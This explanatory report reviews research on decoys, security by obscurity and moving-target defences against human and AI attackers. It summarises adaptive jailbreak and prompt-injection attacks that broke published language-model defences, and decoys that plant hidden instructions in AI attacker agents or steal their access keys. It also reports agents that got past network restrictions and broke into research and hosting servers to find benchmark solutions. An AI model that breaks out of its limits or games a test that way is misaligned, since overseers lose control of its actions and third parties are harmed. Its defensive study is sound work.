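Kahlhofer and colleagues tested, without building a network, whether bait attracts people and whether it distracts them from real weaknesses. They showed 47 volunteers (35 security professionals and 12 hacking competition players) up to 174 short texts of the kind an attacker sees, such as file lists or web server replies. Participants marked the lines they would attack and the lines they thought were traps. When a text contained a trap, they chose to attack one in 37% of their answers and recognised one in 15%. Obvious bait tempted people but also made them suspicious, while very subtle bait mostly went unnoticed.

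To measure distraction, the researchers showed participants the same text with and without an added trap. Across 216 such pairs, participants marked the real weakness 87 times without the trap and 68 times with it. The rate fell from about 40% to 31%, which is the study's often-quoted 22% relative reduction. The test covered only five kinds of trap, and only two had a significant effect on their own.

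Participants knew that some texts contained traps, and faced no penalty for marking too many lines. Some told the researchers they preferred to mark too many rather than too few. When participants marked several lines including a trap, they marked the trap first only 36% of the time. If real intruders behave similarly, they may attack a real target before the decoy, although the order could also reflect people reading from top to bottom. Kahlhofer and Krieger (2026), in *Beyond Guesswork*, still consider the methods for measuring deception underdeveloped.

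### Why decoys can work on a suspicious attacker

An intruder that knows there are decoys still has to work out which machines they are. It will miss some real machines if it avoids everything suspicious, and investigating each one takes time and may set off an alarm. Only one participant in the Tularosa study correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for decoys, reporting that "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot."

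Before Tularosa, Ferguson-Walter and her collaborators followed three red-teamers through four one-day exercises on a working research network. In the first, the team knew nothing about the decoys, which made up 19% of the machines but drew 83% of the attacks. When attacks on the decoys failed, the team blamed their typing or their tools. Before the second exercise, the researchers told the team about the decoys. The team became more cautious and switched to machines running a different version of Windows, but were no better at avoiding decoys. In the third, the researchers said there were decoys when there were none. The team spent a long time looking for them, confidently labelled some real machines as decoys, and never concluded that the warning was false.

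For the last exercise, the researchers gave the team the decoy system's user guide and marketing material. The attackers then avoided detection, but only by using slower, older methods. Ferguson-Walter counts this as a partial success for the defender. The success is smaller if nobody is looking for the intruder, because a slow attack that raises no alarm can still succeed. The team may also have changed its behaviour through practice, since it had only three people, did four exercises in a row and had no comparison group.

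How much suspicion deters an intruder depends on what a mistake costs it. Let p be the chance that a machine is real, G the intruder's gain from attacking a real one, and L its loss from touching a decoy. Attacking is worthwhile if

pG > (1 − p)L.

With 10 real machines and 90 decoys, trying a machine at random is worthwhile only if G, the intruder's gain from reaching a real machine, is more than nine times L, its loss from touching a decoy. If touching a decoy gets the intruder thrown out and it has to find a new way in, L may be large enough to deter it. If the clinic ignores the alert, the intruder loses only a few minutes and has little reason not to try every machine.

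### Why an AI attacker may react differently

Some of the decoys' effects on people depended on human habits. The Tularosa participants who faced decoys without being warned saw 3,015 failure messages from EternalBlue, while each of the other groups saw about 1,100. The researchers suggest that the unwarned participants kept retrying a failed attack because they assumed the fault was theirs. In both Tularosa and Moonraker, participants facing deception reported more confusion, which may have made their work worse. An AI agent may also repeat its mistakes, but there is little reason to expect frustration or self-doubt to affect it in the same way.

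Wasted time also costs an AI attacker less money. An hour spent on decoys costs about $11 at the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, far less than an hour of a skilled professional's time. An AI can also follow several leads at once, so it can pursue a fake target without abandoning a real one. *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (hrbrmstr, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Horizon3.ai gave the Honeyquest texts to 21 AI models. The models fell for about 78% of the traps, roughly twice the human rate, but the traps barely distracted them from the real weaknesses.

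## The view that a stronger attacker finds the way round

Sceptics expect a good enough intruder to get past both random guards and decoys. They don't dispute von Neumann's theorem, but they argue that defenders tend to hide things an attacker can find out or do without, and that many defences look strong only because nobody has attacked them seriously. If a defence holds at one point, they expect the intruder to go in somewhere else.

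### The enemy knows the system

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. Armies had been sending far more messages since the invention of the telegraph, and the enemy could easily capture a codebook. His second rule was that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy stole the system, which Claude Shannon later restated as "the enemy knows the system". Only the key had to stay secret, and officers could memorise it and change it at will.

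Kerckhoffs's rule permits secrets that the defender can easily replace. Pavlovic (2011), in *Gaming security by obscurity*, compares two kinds of lock. A burglar who knows how a door lock works still needs the right key, whereas a child-proof lock usually has no key and stops only people who haven't worked out the mechanism. The encryption on DVDs was closer to a child-proof lock. Every disc had to carry its own key so that players could read it, so anyone who learned where to look could copy the film. Under the rule, the clinic can rely on keeping its records server's current address secret, but not on keeping its hourly schedule or its brand of decoy secret.

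Kerckhoffs's rule is that a system should still be secure if its design becomes known. The clinic can still keep its network plan secret. Governments often keep the design of their ciphers for classified information secret as an extra layer of protection.

Many security specialists go further and argue that secret designs are harmful. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, tested this argument with a game-theoretic model in which hackers choose which systems to examine. Honest hackers report the flaws they find, criminals exploit or sell them, and closed systems take more work to examine than open ones. Suppose examining a closed product takes £5,000 worth of work, and a flaw is worth £2,000 to an honest hacker and £50,000 to a criminal. Only the criminal will examine it. Park and Park prove that, with enough hackers, criminals are more likely to be the first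 to find a flaw in a closed system than in an open one.

The proof requires that at least some honest hackers can examine open systems at no cost, and it may not hold if everyone has some small cost. It also applies better to widely used software than to the clinic. Few honest researchers would volunteer to inspect one clinic's network, so publishing the plan would mostly help intruders.

### Pavlovic's case for obscurity

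Pavlovic thinks cryptographers overestimate the attacker. Shannon's attacker had unlimited computing power. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman assumed a more realistic attacker that can't finish very long calculations, and modern encryption relies on that limit. But cryptographers still assume that if a practical method of attack exists, the attacker will find it. Pavlovic calls this attacker an "omnipotent programmer". He asks whether defenders could also rely on limits to an attacker's ability to invent attacks.

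His example uses the open question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. If they can, P = NP, but most computer scientists believe they can't (P ≠ NP). Suppose nobody could break a system without producing a proof that P = NP. If most computer scientists are right, no successful attack on it exists. Now suppose that breaking a second system would produce a proof that P ≠ NP. An attack on this one may well exist, and may even be quick to run, but finding it would mean solving a problem that the best mathematicians have failed to solve for decades.

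Pavlovic calls the work needed to find an attack its logical complexity, to distinguish it from the work needed to run it. Let F be the work of finding the attack, d the work of turning it into a proof, and W the least work that would produce a proof by any method. Finding the attack and then converting it is one way to get a proof, so

F + d ≥ W, which gives F ≥ W − d.

If the proof is very hard to find and the conversion is easy, the attack must be almost as hard to find as the proof. (This assumes that the design of the system contains no hints that make the conversion easier.)

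Pavlovic's defence relies on the difficulty of inventing an attack, not on hiding the design. He accepts that attackers can usually work out how a program functions by taking it apart, and assumes that they can read the code. But he left most of the theory to future work and offered no practical way to build such a system. The protection also disappears once anyone finds an attack, because others can then copy it easily, and the defender has to replace the whole design instead of just a key.

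### When AI makes invention cheap

When Pavlovic wrote, inventing an attack on well-made software took scarce experts weeks. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe how quickly that changed at Anthropic. They asked two models to write exploits (programs that use a flaw to attack a system) for known flaws in the Firefox browser. The older model, Opus 4.6, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Staff with no security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete exploit by morning. A search costing less than $20,000 found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model can also reconstruct plausible source code from a finished program, so keeping code private protects a company less than it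 used to.

AI can also invent methods of attack. *Claudini*, from March 2026, describes AI agents that designed algorithms for attacking language models. These algorithms outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The agents worked without human help, but they had full access to the internals of the models they attacked, which outsiders usually lack. OpenAI reserves its "Critical" cyber rating for models that can, among other things, devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a general goal. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level.

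Carlini and colleagues point out that Mythos Preview mostly combined known techniques, as human attackers usually do. But this doesn't make relying on obscurity much safer, because most designs can be broken without an original idea. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to weaken defences that make an attack tedious more than those that put up a hard barrier. One of the hard barriers they cite is a form of unpredictability, in which the operating system places its code at random locations in memory. Mythos Preview got past this on Linux, but only after finding a second flaw that revealed the locations.

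AI models that make new attacks easier to invent also help defenders, who can use them to find and fix flaws first. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the long run. But fixing a flaw properly is harder than stopping the attack that exposed it. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) notes that a repair that stops the original exploit may fail against the next one.

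### The record in machine learning

The sceptics' best evidence comes from machine learning, where researchers regularly publish defences and others try to break them. Some early defences protected image-recognition programs, which an attacker can fool by changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice. To find the right change, the attacker repeatedly calculates how to alter each pixel to make a mistake more likely. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference and found that seven worked by disrupting this calculation. They beat six of the seven completely and the other partly.

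One of the six resized each picture at random and added a random border before trying to recognise it. Its designers' strongest attack had reduced the program's accuracy to 32.8%, and they dismissed an attack covering many more of the random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues knew how the program made its choices but not what it would choose each time, so they averaged their calculation of how to alter each picture over the random choices. This reduced the accuracy to zero, and the altered pictures fooled the program ten times out of ten.

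This randomness failed because one altered picture worked whatever the program chose, so the attacker did not need to predict the choice. The technician's random guard is different because an attack on the patient records fails whenever the technician is watching them. An intruder also cannot find the right address by averaging 65,536 possible ones. Randomising a defence helps only if an attack that works against one choice fails against many of the others.

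Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the claims for the two remaining defences. Both trained the program on altered pictures, which is closer to hardening it than to making it unpredictable. With the better defence, the program still recognised 47% of pictures correctly under attack.

Defences for language models have a similar record. They mostly aim to prevent jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to give forbidden help, or prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. One defence let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks but 96% of the adapted ones, and the most resistant filter let through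 71% of the adapted attacks.

Two of the 12 defenses relied on a secret, much like a canary. One of these, MELON, runs the model a second time with a hidden dummy task and raises an alarm if the model repeats any action from the first run. Keeping MELON's design secret gave some protection, but attacks on one model still succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 95% when the attacker knew the full design.

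Newer defences may do better. *APEX* (2026), which presents a defence for AI agents, reports that no attacks succeeded in its own adaptive tests on two benchmarks. Most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had similar results at first, so the APEX result will be more convincing if outsiders try to break the defence and fail.

### What a second attempt is worth

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured how much attackers gain from trying again. They set three leading models against one another in 945 contests, in which the attacker tried to make the defender break a rule, such as by revealing a password. On the first attempt, attackers succeeded 0% to 1% of the time, depending on the defending model. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded 7.9% to 16.8% of the time, and the rate was still rising when the contests ended.

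In a smaller test, Jain and colleagues let some attackers see their earlier attempts and the defender's replies. These attackers won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers with the same number of attempts but no memory won none. But *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes an experiment in which attackers that adapted over ten turns did no better than attackers that repeated their first turn ten times. Repetition alone can still be enough, as it is for an intruder that returns to the clinic's randomly guarded servers every night.

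The same contests give some support to defence by diversity. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful attacks against the model each had originally beaten, 67% succeeded again, but only 12% succeeded against a different model. The protection was uneven, as attacks that had worked on GPT-5.4 also beat Gemini in 26 of 36 trials.

### Using another door

An intruder can also avoid an unpredictable defence altogether. Suppose it would take 40 hours to find the clinic's records server by searching the network, eight hours to get in through a supplier's portal, and six to trick a receptionist into giving up a password. Moving the server might raise the 40 hours to 400, but the intruder can still get in after six. If the clinic then trains its receptionists well enough to raise the six hours to 60, the intruder will use the portal, and the clinic will have gained only two hours. With n routes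 that cost c₁ to cₙ, the cost to the intruder is

min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ).

Pavlovic's Fortification Principle is that a defender has to protect every route because an attacker needs only one. Making one route harder therefore helps only if it is the easiest, and only until another becomes easier.

AI attackers already switch routes in this way. In one of Anthropic's tests, a file server rejected any request that didn't include a value with about four billion possibilities. Mythos Preview could have tried them all, but it found that another service on the same machine gave out enough information to narrow the value down to a few guesses. In July 2026, OpenAI agents running with reduced safeguards searched for a benchmark's solutions. They used previously unknown flaws to get past network restrictions, and broke into OpenAI's research systems and the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models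 and data. Switching is also easier for an AI than for a person, because agents can keep going after many failed attempts, as *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) points out.

A stronger attacker doesn't always find another way in, though. Mythos Preview found many flaws in Linux that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them remotely. GPT-6 Astra did no better in Irregular's tests on fully hardened targets, so the sceptics' case is stronger for whole networks such as Zero Energy.

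Pavlovic also argues that the advantage shifts to the defender once the attacker is inside, because any one sign the intruder fails to hide can reveal it. He illustrates this with a simple game in which the defender gives up a little territory as bait and learns how the attacker moves. The defender wins in the long run, but only because the attacker keeps taking the bait, which a capable AI may not do.

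### Making failed attempts costly

Defenders reply that failed attempts had too few consequences in these tests. Nasr and colleagues allowed their automated attacker up to 800 attempts per task, without locking it out after the first few failures, and it typically needed between 13 and 110 to find an attack that worked. In a competition they ran for human attackers, participants eventually beat every defence, but fewer than 3% of their submissions succeeded on each model tested with MELON. On a live network, some of those failures could have set off an alarm.

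The value of an alarm depends on how often it catches a failed attempt. Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds and c the chance that a failed attempt gets the intruder thrown out for good. If the intruder keeps trying until it succeeds or the defender catches it, its chance of success is

s / (s + (1 − s)c).

| Chance of success per attempt | Nobody catches failures | Defender catches 10% of failures | Defender catches 50% of failures |
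|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 9% | 2% |
| 10% | 100% | 53% | 18% |

A more capable attacker is likely to succeed more often and give itself away less often. It may also come back under another identity, so the defender has to recognise it. The defenders in the main *Adaptive Adversaries* contests couldn't do that, because they kept no memory of earlier attempts. In a separate test, giving them a memory cut the attackers' success rate from 57% to 31%. OpenAI takes a similar approach on its live service, where it applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers higher risk and monitors more of their activity.

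Sceptics can answer that an attacker doesn't have to learn on the live network. Anthropic's researchers studied closed-source programs entirely offline, where the owners' alarms could not detect them. An intruder could similarly buy the brand of decoy the clinic uses and practise on it for as long as it liked before first attacking the clinic, though practice would not reveal the records server's current address.

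## How much moving the target costs an attacker

The more of an intruder's work relied on a secret, such as the address of the clinic's records server, the more the intruder loses when the clinic replaces it. *Toward Proactive, Adaptive Defense* (Cho, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) lists many things a defender can change, including memory layouts, network addresses, operating systems and whole virtual machines.

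| What the defender changes | What the attacker loses | What the attacker keeps |
|---|---|---|
| A program's memory layout | The memory locations it had worked out | The flaw in the program |
| Network addresses | Its map of the network | Stolen passwords, and knowledge of what each machine runs |
| Operating system or software version | Attacks built for the old version | Attacks that work on both versions |
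| A whole machine, rebuilt from a clean copy | Its foothold, and anything it stored in memory | Files it has copied, and any flaw that is also in the clean copy |

Rebuilding machines removes more of an attacker's progress than other ways of moving the target, but it can also hide an intrusion. *ADA* (Sheriff, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that keeps destroying and replacing the machines that run AI services. Each replacement has a new address and an empty memory, but by default it keeps the old machine's stored data and settings. Sheriff and colleagues warn that very frequent replacement could remove an intruder before anyone notices, leaving the intruder free to break in again the same way.

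### Guessing a memory layout

The most widely used moving defence is address space layout randomisation (ASLR), which all the major operating systems include. Many attacks make a program jump to code already in its memory, so the attacker has to know where that code is. ASLR places the main regions of memory at random locations when the program starts, and an attacker who guesses wrong usually crashes the program.

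Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, tested ASLR on a web server with a 32-bit processor, where the location they needed had only 16 bits of entropy. Over ten trials, their attack took 216 seconds on average to succeed, and 810 seconds at most. The conditions favored the attacker because the two machines shared a fast local network, the server accepted 150 connections at once, and it restarted each crashed process with the same layout.

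Shacham and colleagues expected 64-bit processors to solve the problem by providing at least 40 bits, but the number has often been lower. On 64-bit Linux, shared libraries (code that many programs use) typically had 28 bits. In 2022, a change meant to improve performance cut this to 19 bits for large libraries. Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, later raised its settings to compensate. The table shows how long guessing would take on average at the speed of the 2004 attack.

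| Entropy | Average time to guess |
|---|---|
| 16 bits | 216 seconds |
| 19 bits | 29 minutes |
| 28 bits | 10 days |
| 40 bits | 115 years |

Guessing also causes crashes that a defender can detect. With 40 bits of randomness, the attacker would crash the program about 550 billion times on average. Shacham and colleagues doubted that an alarm triggered by crashes would help much with only 16 bits, because an administrator could not diagnose the problem in the 216 seconds the attack took, and an automatic shutdown would let anyone take the server offline. An attacker could also guess slowly enough to avoid the alarm. If ten crashes a minute set it off, an attacker making nine guesses a minute would still find a 16-bit layout in about two and a half days. At 40 bits, the same attack would take more than 100,000 years.

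With that much entropy, an attacker does better to look for a leaked address than to guess. ASLR usually moves each region of memory as a block, so one leaked address can reveal where everything else in the region is. Unlike guessing, finding a leak takes skill. Claude Mythos Preview got past Linux's random layout by finding one.

### Why constant re-randomisation at most doubles the guessing

Drawing a new layout after every guess sounds much stronger than keeping the same one, but Shacham and colleagues showed that it adds very little. Suppose there are N equally likely layouts. If the layout stays the same, the attacker can cross off each wrong guess. The right layout is equally likely to be the first it tries, the second, or any other up to the Nth, so the average number of guesses is

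(1 + 2 + … + N) / N = (N + 1) / 2.

If the defender draws a new layout before every guess, crossing off old guesses is useless, and each guess succeeds with probability 1/N. Let E be the average number of guesses. The attacker always makes one guess, and with probability 1 − 1/N it fails and is back where it started, so

E = 1 + (1 − 1/N)E, which gives E = N.

With 16 bits, N is 65,536, so constant re-randomisation raises the average number of guesses from about 32,768 to 65,536. The increase is a factor of 2N/(N + 1), which is always less than two, and moving more than once between guesses adds nothing. The defender could get the same benefit from a fixed target with one more bit of entropy.

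Re-randomisation does remove the attacker's certainty of success. An attacker is sure to find a fixed 16-bit layout within 65,536 guesses, but if the layout is redrawn after every guess, there is still a 37% chance that all of them fail. *Toward a Theory of Cyber Attacks* (Valizadeh and van Dijk, 2019) describes a measure of this protection called security capacity. A defence has a capacity of at least c bits if an attacker's chance of winning within 2ᵗ steps is never more than 2ᵗ⁻ᶜ. Constantly redrawing a 16-bit layout gives a capacity of 16, so 1,024 guesses have at most a 1 in 64 chance of success. With 40 bits, that limit falls to about one in a billion.

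### Attacks that build up knowledge

Moving helps more when the attacker has to build up knowledge over time. Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight, in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses*, compared what repeated re-randomisation adds against five kinds of attack:

| How the attack works | What re-randomisation adds |
|---|---|
| It doesn't depend on the secret | Nothing |
| It tricks the program into applying the secret for the attacker | Nothing |
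| It guesses the whole secret, or enough of it | At most double the work |
| It reads the secret through a leak, then attacks | Protection only if the secret changes between the leak and the attack |
| It works out the secret piece by piece | Possibly a great deal |

Well before AI models could write attacks, Evans and colleagues noted that software can turn leaked information into an attack automatically. The defender then has only the time two messages take to travel to the attacker and back, usually a fraction of a second.

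Piece-by-piece attacks are slower. Suppose a key is four bytes long, each byte has 256 possible values, and the attacker can tell when it has one byte right. It can find a fixed key in 514 guesses on average, whereas guessing all four bytes together would take about two billion. If the defender changes the key after every m guesses, the attacker has to find all four bytes within m guesses or start again. For m up to 256, its chance with each key is

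m(m − 1)(m − 2)(m − 3) / (24 × 256⁴).

| Key changes after | Chance of success per key | Average guesses needed |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Certain | 514 |
| 100 guesses | 1 in 1,095 | 110,000 |
| 25 guesses | 1 in 340,000 | 8.5 million |
| 4 guesses | 1 in 4.3 billion | 17 billion |

Evans and colleagues judged that changing the key every 50 or 100 guesses is ineffective, because the attacker's chance of success soon passes 90%. They also reported that a defender can change this kind of key every tenth of a second, which slows the program by 14% on average.

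Whether that is fast enough depends heavily on the attacker's speed. An attacker making 150 guesses a second, roughly the speed of the 2004 attack, gets 15 guesses per key and needs 3.6 days on average. An attacker ten times as fast gets 150 guesses per key and needs about 21 seconds. The difference is so large because the attacker must guess all four bytes before the key changes, so the chance of success grows with roughly the fourth power of the attacker's speed.

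Evans and colleagues also describe a defence that needs no secret key. The defender runs two copies of a program whose memory addresses never overlap, and sends every input to both. An attack that relies on a particular address can work on only one of them, so the copies behave differently and the system raises an alarm. Running two copies doubles much of the computation, and it doesn't stop attacks that never use an address.

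### The attack window

Speed matters in the same way when the attacker isn't guessing at all. Suppose each network layout lasts for time T, and an attack that depends on the layout takes time a. An attack that starts at a random moment will finish in time only if at least a remains before the next change. The chance of this is

(T − a) / T = 1 − a/T,

or zero if a is longer than T.

| Layout lasts | 20-hour attack | 20-minute attack |
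|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 17% | 99% |
| 1 hour | 0% | 67% |
| 24 minutes | 0% | 17% |
| 20 minutes | 0% | 0% |

A clinic that changes its layout once a day would stop most 20-hour attacks (17% would succeed) but almost no 20-minute ones. To limit the faster attacker to the same 17% success rate, the clinic would have to change its layout every 24 minutes, which is 60 times as often, because the attacker is 60 times as fast.

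The 17% is also optimistic for the defender. An intruder that can keep trying will need six attempts on average, and one that notices each change can start right after it, so a 20-hour attack will always fit into a 24-hour window. In *Single Controller Stochastic Games for Optimized Moving Target Defense* (Eldosouky, Saad and Niyato, 2016), the defender of a wireless network therefore changes its encryption before the quickest possible attack can finish. The fastest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours 18 minutes, but a defender could not have known that in advance. And a change would have interrupted only the steps that relied on whatever it changed.

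Okhravi, Riordan and Carter (2014), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Dynamic Platform Techniques as a Defensive Mechanism*, measured attack windows on real machines. They moved a running program at random among up to five operating systems, leaving it on each for 40 to 60 seconds. Two real attacks could disable three of the five systems. The attacker won if, for long enough without a break, it controlled whichever system the program was running on. The researchers ran 300 trials of each arrangement.

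With all five systems in use, the program has a 3/5 chance of starting on a vulnerable one. If it does, two of the four systems it can move to next are also vulnerable, since it never uses the same system twice in a row. The chance of two vulnerable systems in a row is therefore 3/5 × 2/4, or 30%, and the chance of three is 15%. This means moving helps most against an attacker that needs control for a long time, such as one copying a large database.

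The attacker did better against larger sets of systems when it needed between 60 and 120 seconds of control. This is probably because a program with only two systems alternates between them, so one system that isn't vulnerable is enough to interrupt every attack, whereas a program with five can switch from one vulnerable system straight to another. Larger sets were safer against attacks that needed more than 120 seconds.

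### Choosing when to move

An attacker who knows a defender's fixed schedule can choose the best time to strike. If the clinic changes the records server's password every midnight, an intruder who steals it at 00:10 can use it for nearly 24 hours. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) studies this problem through a game in which an attacker and a defender compete for control of something like a password. Either player can move at any time to take control, but neither can see who has control until it moves. Each player's score is the share of time it has control, minus a penalty for its moves.

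The clinic can avoid a predictable schedule by drawing the time until each password reset from an exponential distribution. If resets are 24 hours apart on average, the chance of one in the next hour is always about 4%, whether the last was a minute ago or a week ago. Knowing when the last reset happened therefore doesn't help the intruder predict the next one. Van Dijk and colleagues proved that the intruder's best strategy is then to steal the password at regular intervals and ignore what it has learned about the timing of resets.

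Let x be the time between thefts divided by the average time between resets. The chance that a stolen password still works falls exponentially with time, and averaging it over the interval between thefts gives the share of time the intruder has control:

(1 − e⁻ˣ) / x.

An intruder who steals the password once a day, just after the midnight reset, has control almost all the time. If the resets are memoryless but still average one a day, daily theft gives the intruder control only 63% of the time, and reaching 98% requires a theft every hour. This helps the clinic if each theft takes a lot of effort or might set off an alarm, but much less if an AI agent can repeat the theft easily and unnoticed.

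The defender can also try to make attacks unprofitable. On average, a theft gives the intruder control for no longer than the average time between resets. Suppose a theft costs $168, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, and control is worth $42 an hour to the intruder. If the clinic resets the password every four hours on average, the intruder can't make a profit. If the cost of a theft fell by 90%, the clinic would have to reset the password every 24 minutes on average. Van Dijk and colleagues stress that this approach is worthwhile only if the defender's moves cost much less than the attacker's.

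FlipIt applies well to attackers that want lasting control, such as spies reading a director's email. It applies less well to the theft of patient records, because an intruder that has copied them doesn't need to keep control.

The cost of a move can also depend on the old and new setups, as in the Stackelberg game studied in *Optimal Timing of Moving Target Defense* (Li and Zheng, 2019). Some setups in the game also take longer to break into than others. The defender commits to rules for how long to keep each setup and how likely it is to switch to each of the others. The attacker learns these rules and guesses which setup will come next. Suppose an attack takes a fixed time a, and a period lasts a longer time T. If the attacker guesses right with probability p, it controls the system for an average of p(T − a) in that period.

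A simplified version shows when switching is worthwhile. Suppose the intruder always finds the new setup, and a switch costs the clinic as much as c hours of intrusion. In each period, the clinic loses T − a hours to the intruder and c to the switch. Its average loss per hour is

(T − a + c) / T = 1 − (a − c)/T.

If the clinic never switches, its loss is 100%, because the intruder stays in control. Switching is therefore worthwhile only if c is less than a. If c is one hour, a daily switch cuts the loss from a 20-hour attack to 21%. Against a 20-minute attack, the same switch raises the loss to 103%, so the clinic would do better not to switch. Choosing the next setup at random can reduce the loss further, but Li and Zheng allow the attacker only one guess per period, and a fast intruder might be able to try several setups.

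Other theoretical work also finds that moving can leave a defender worse off. Bose, Paruchuri and Kumar (2024), in *A Factored MDP Approach to Moving Target Defense with Dynamic Threat Modeling*, prove that for every way of switching between setups, there is some adaptive attacker against which the defender would have done better keeping the best single setup. The extra loss grows in proportion to time. But a defender can't know beforehand which setup will prove best, and the theorem doesn't show that such attackers are common. Anderson and Mitchell, in *Parameterizing Moving Target Defenses*, built two mathematical models of a moving defence and found that some settings made the protected system less secure.

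### Costs and results in practice

After more than a decade of research, few moving defences apart from ASLR are in wide use. One probable reason is that changes that confuse attackers also disrupt users and administrators. Cho and colleagues describe a survey of 120 security experts that compared the cost and effectiveness of 39 techniques. Randomising memory layouts or machine instructions ranked best and randomising networks worst. The survey collected opinions, and measured effectiveness only by how much extra work a technique caused the attacker.

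One early method of changing network addresses could cut off active connections and allowed at most one change every 15 minutes. Li (2026), in *LLM*, describes a newer system that changes machines' addresses mainly when somebody is scanning the network. It predicts which addresses the scan will try next and moves machines off them. (The title refers to a "look-ahead" method that uses a small neural network, not to large language models.)

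In Li's test, eight machines shared 256 addresses on an emulated network, and the new system was more secure and had lower overhead than the baseline method. But the attacker used a standard scanning tool and followed simulated patterns of behaviour. An attacker that scanned at random would be much harder to predict. An intruder that controls an authorised machine might also be able to look up the current addresses, as with the clinic's reception computers.

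Some research on power grids models an attacker that learns. Grid operators estimate the state of the network from sensor readings, and an attacker that knows the network's electrical properties can send false readings that look consistent. The operator can expose these by slightly changing the properties of some power lines, because readings designed for the old settings no longer fit. In *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion*, Xiao and Weng (2026) trained an AI system to propose several good sets of changes at a time and compared it in simulation with a standard method that calculates just one.

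| Simulated grid with 118 connection points | Standard method | Xiao and Weng's method |
|---|---|---|
| False readings detected | 95.7% | 98.5% |
| Added cost of generating power, per hour | $5,300 | $1,700 |
| Computing time per set of changes | 19.5 seconds | 0.59 seconds |

Those detection rates are for an attacker that knows only the old settings. Xiao and Weng also tested an attacker that trained a small neural network on past readings. The more readings it collected, the less often the operator detected its attacks. Detection fell fastest under the standard method, which tends to choose similar settings whenever conditions are similar. It held up better when the operator always picked the option with the highest score, and best when the operator chose at random from up to five good options. So choosing at random among even a few good options can help against an attacker that learns.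 Earlier research suggests that hourly changes may be practical on a grid, but the operator would need to change settings more often against an attacker that learned faster.

No published study appears to have tested a continually moving network against a frontier AI attacker. Okhravi and colleagues used two ready-made attacks, Li used a scanning tool, and Xiao and Weng's attacker was a small neural network built for one task. The closest evidence is Mythos Preview's success against Linux's random memory layout. Linux chooses the layout of its core code only once, at start-up, so the target didn't move while the model worked.

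## Whether decoys protect real systems from AI attackers

Researchers have tested decoys on AI attackers much more often than they have tested moving networks. A convincing test needs a real target with a flaw the attacker can exploit, and attacks on the same target without decoys for comparison. An agent that fails on a network full of decoys may have been too weak to succeed even without them.

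### The first experiments

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, built Mantis, a system that adds one fake service to a machine. When an agent breaks into the fake, the reply includes hidden instructions for the agent's language model. These either send the agent through an endless tree of fake folders or get it to open its own computer to the defender, which raises legal problems. The attackers were agents running GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and the targets were three practice machines from a training site that rates them "very easy". Without Mantis, the agents succeeded in 58 of 60 runs. With it, they succeeded in 15 of 240. (Pasquini and colleagues put the attackers' success rate below 5%, but the results they list come to about 6%.)

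*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) used 15 techniques, most of which need no hidden instructions, and reported a 100% success rate in protecting 11 practice machines. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *The Best Defense is a Good Offense* (2024), had reported rates of up to 90%. Their techniques exploited weaknesses in the models of the time, which tended to treat whatever they read as true, lose track of details, and follow one lead to the end before trying another. Pasquini and colleagues accepted that attackers could adapt once they knew about such defences.

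*Perry* (2025) describes a tool for testing decoys on emulated networks. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet stole data in 2 of 10 runs without decoys and in none of 30 runs with them. In the runs with decoys, it aimed about 90% of its commands at them. Two successes are too few to show with confidence that the decoys prevented theft. If the decoys had made no difference, both successes would still have fallen among the ten runs without them about 6% of the time.

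### Decoys beside an open flaw

The attackers of 2026 are far stronger than earlier ones. In three of that year's experiments, they could reach the real flaw the whole time, so the decoys had to keep them busy or mislead them.

*AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) tested a decoy in a web application that had a real flaw elsewhere. A language model wrote the decoy's replies to suit whatever the attacker had just tried. The researchers ran eight publicly available attack agents, each with two different models and three attempts per pairing. Without the decoy, 46 of the 48 attacks on the real flaw succeeded (95.8%). With it, 38 did (79.2%). Five of the eight prevented attacks came from two pairings, both using the cheap DeepSeek V4-Flash model. The decoy was also designed to trick the agents into handing over the access keys for their own AI models, and it obtained a key in nine runs.

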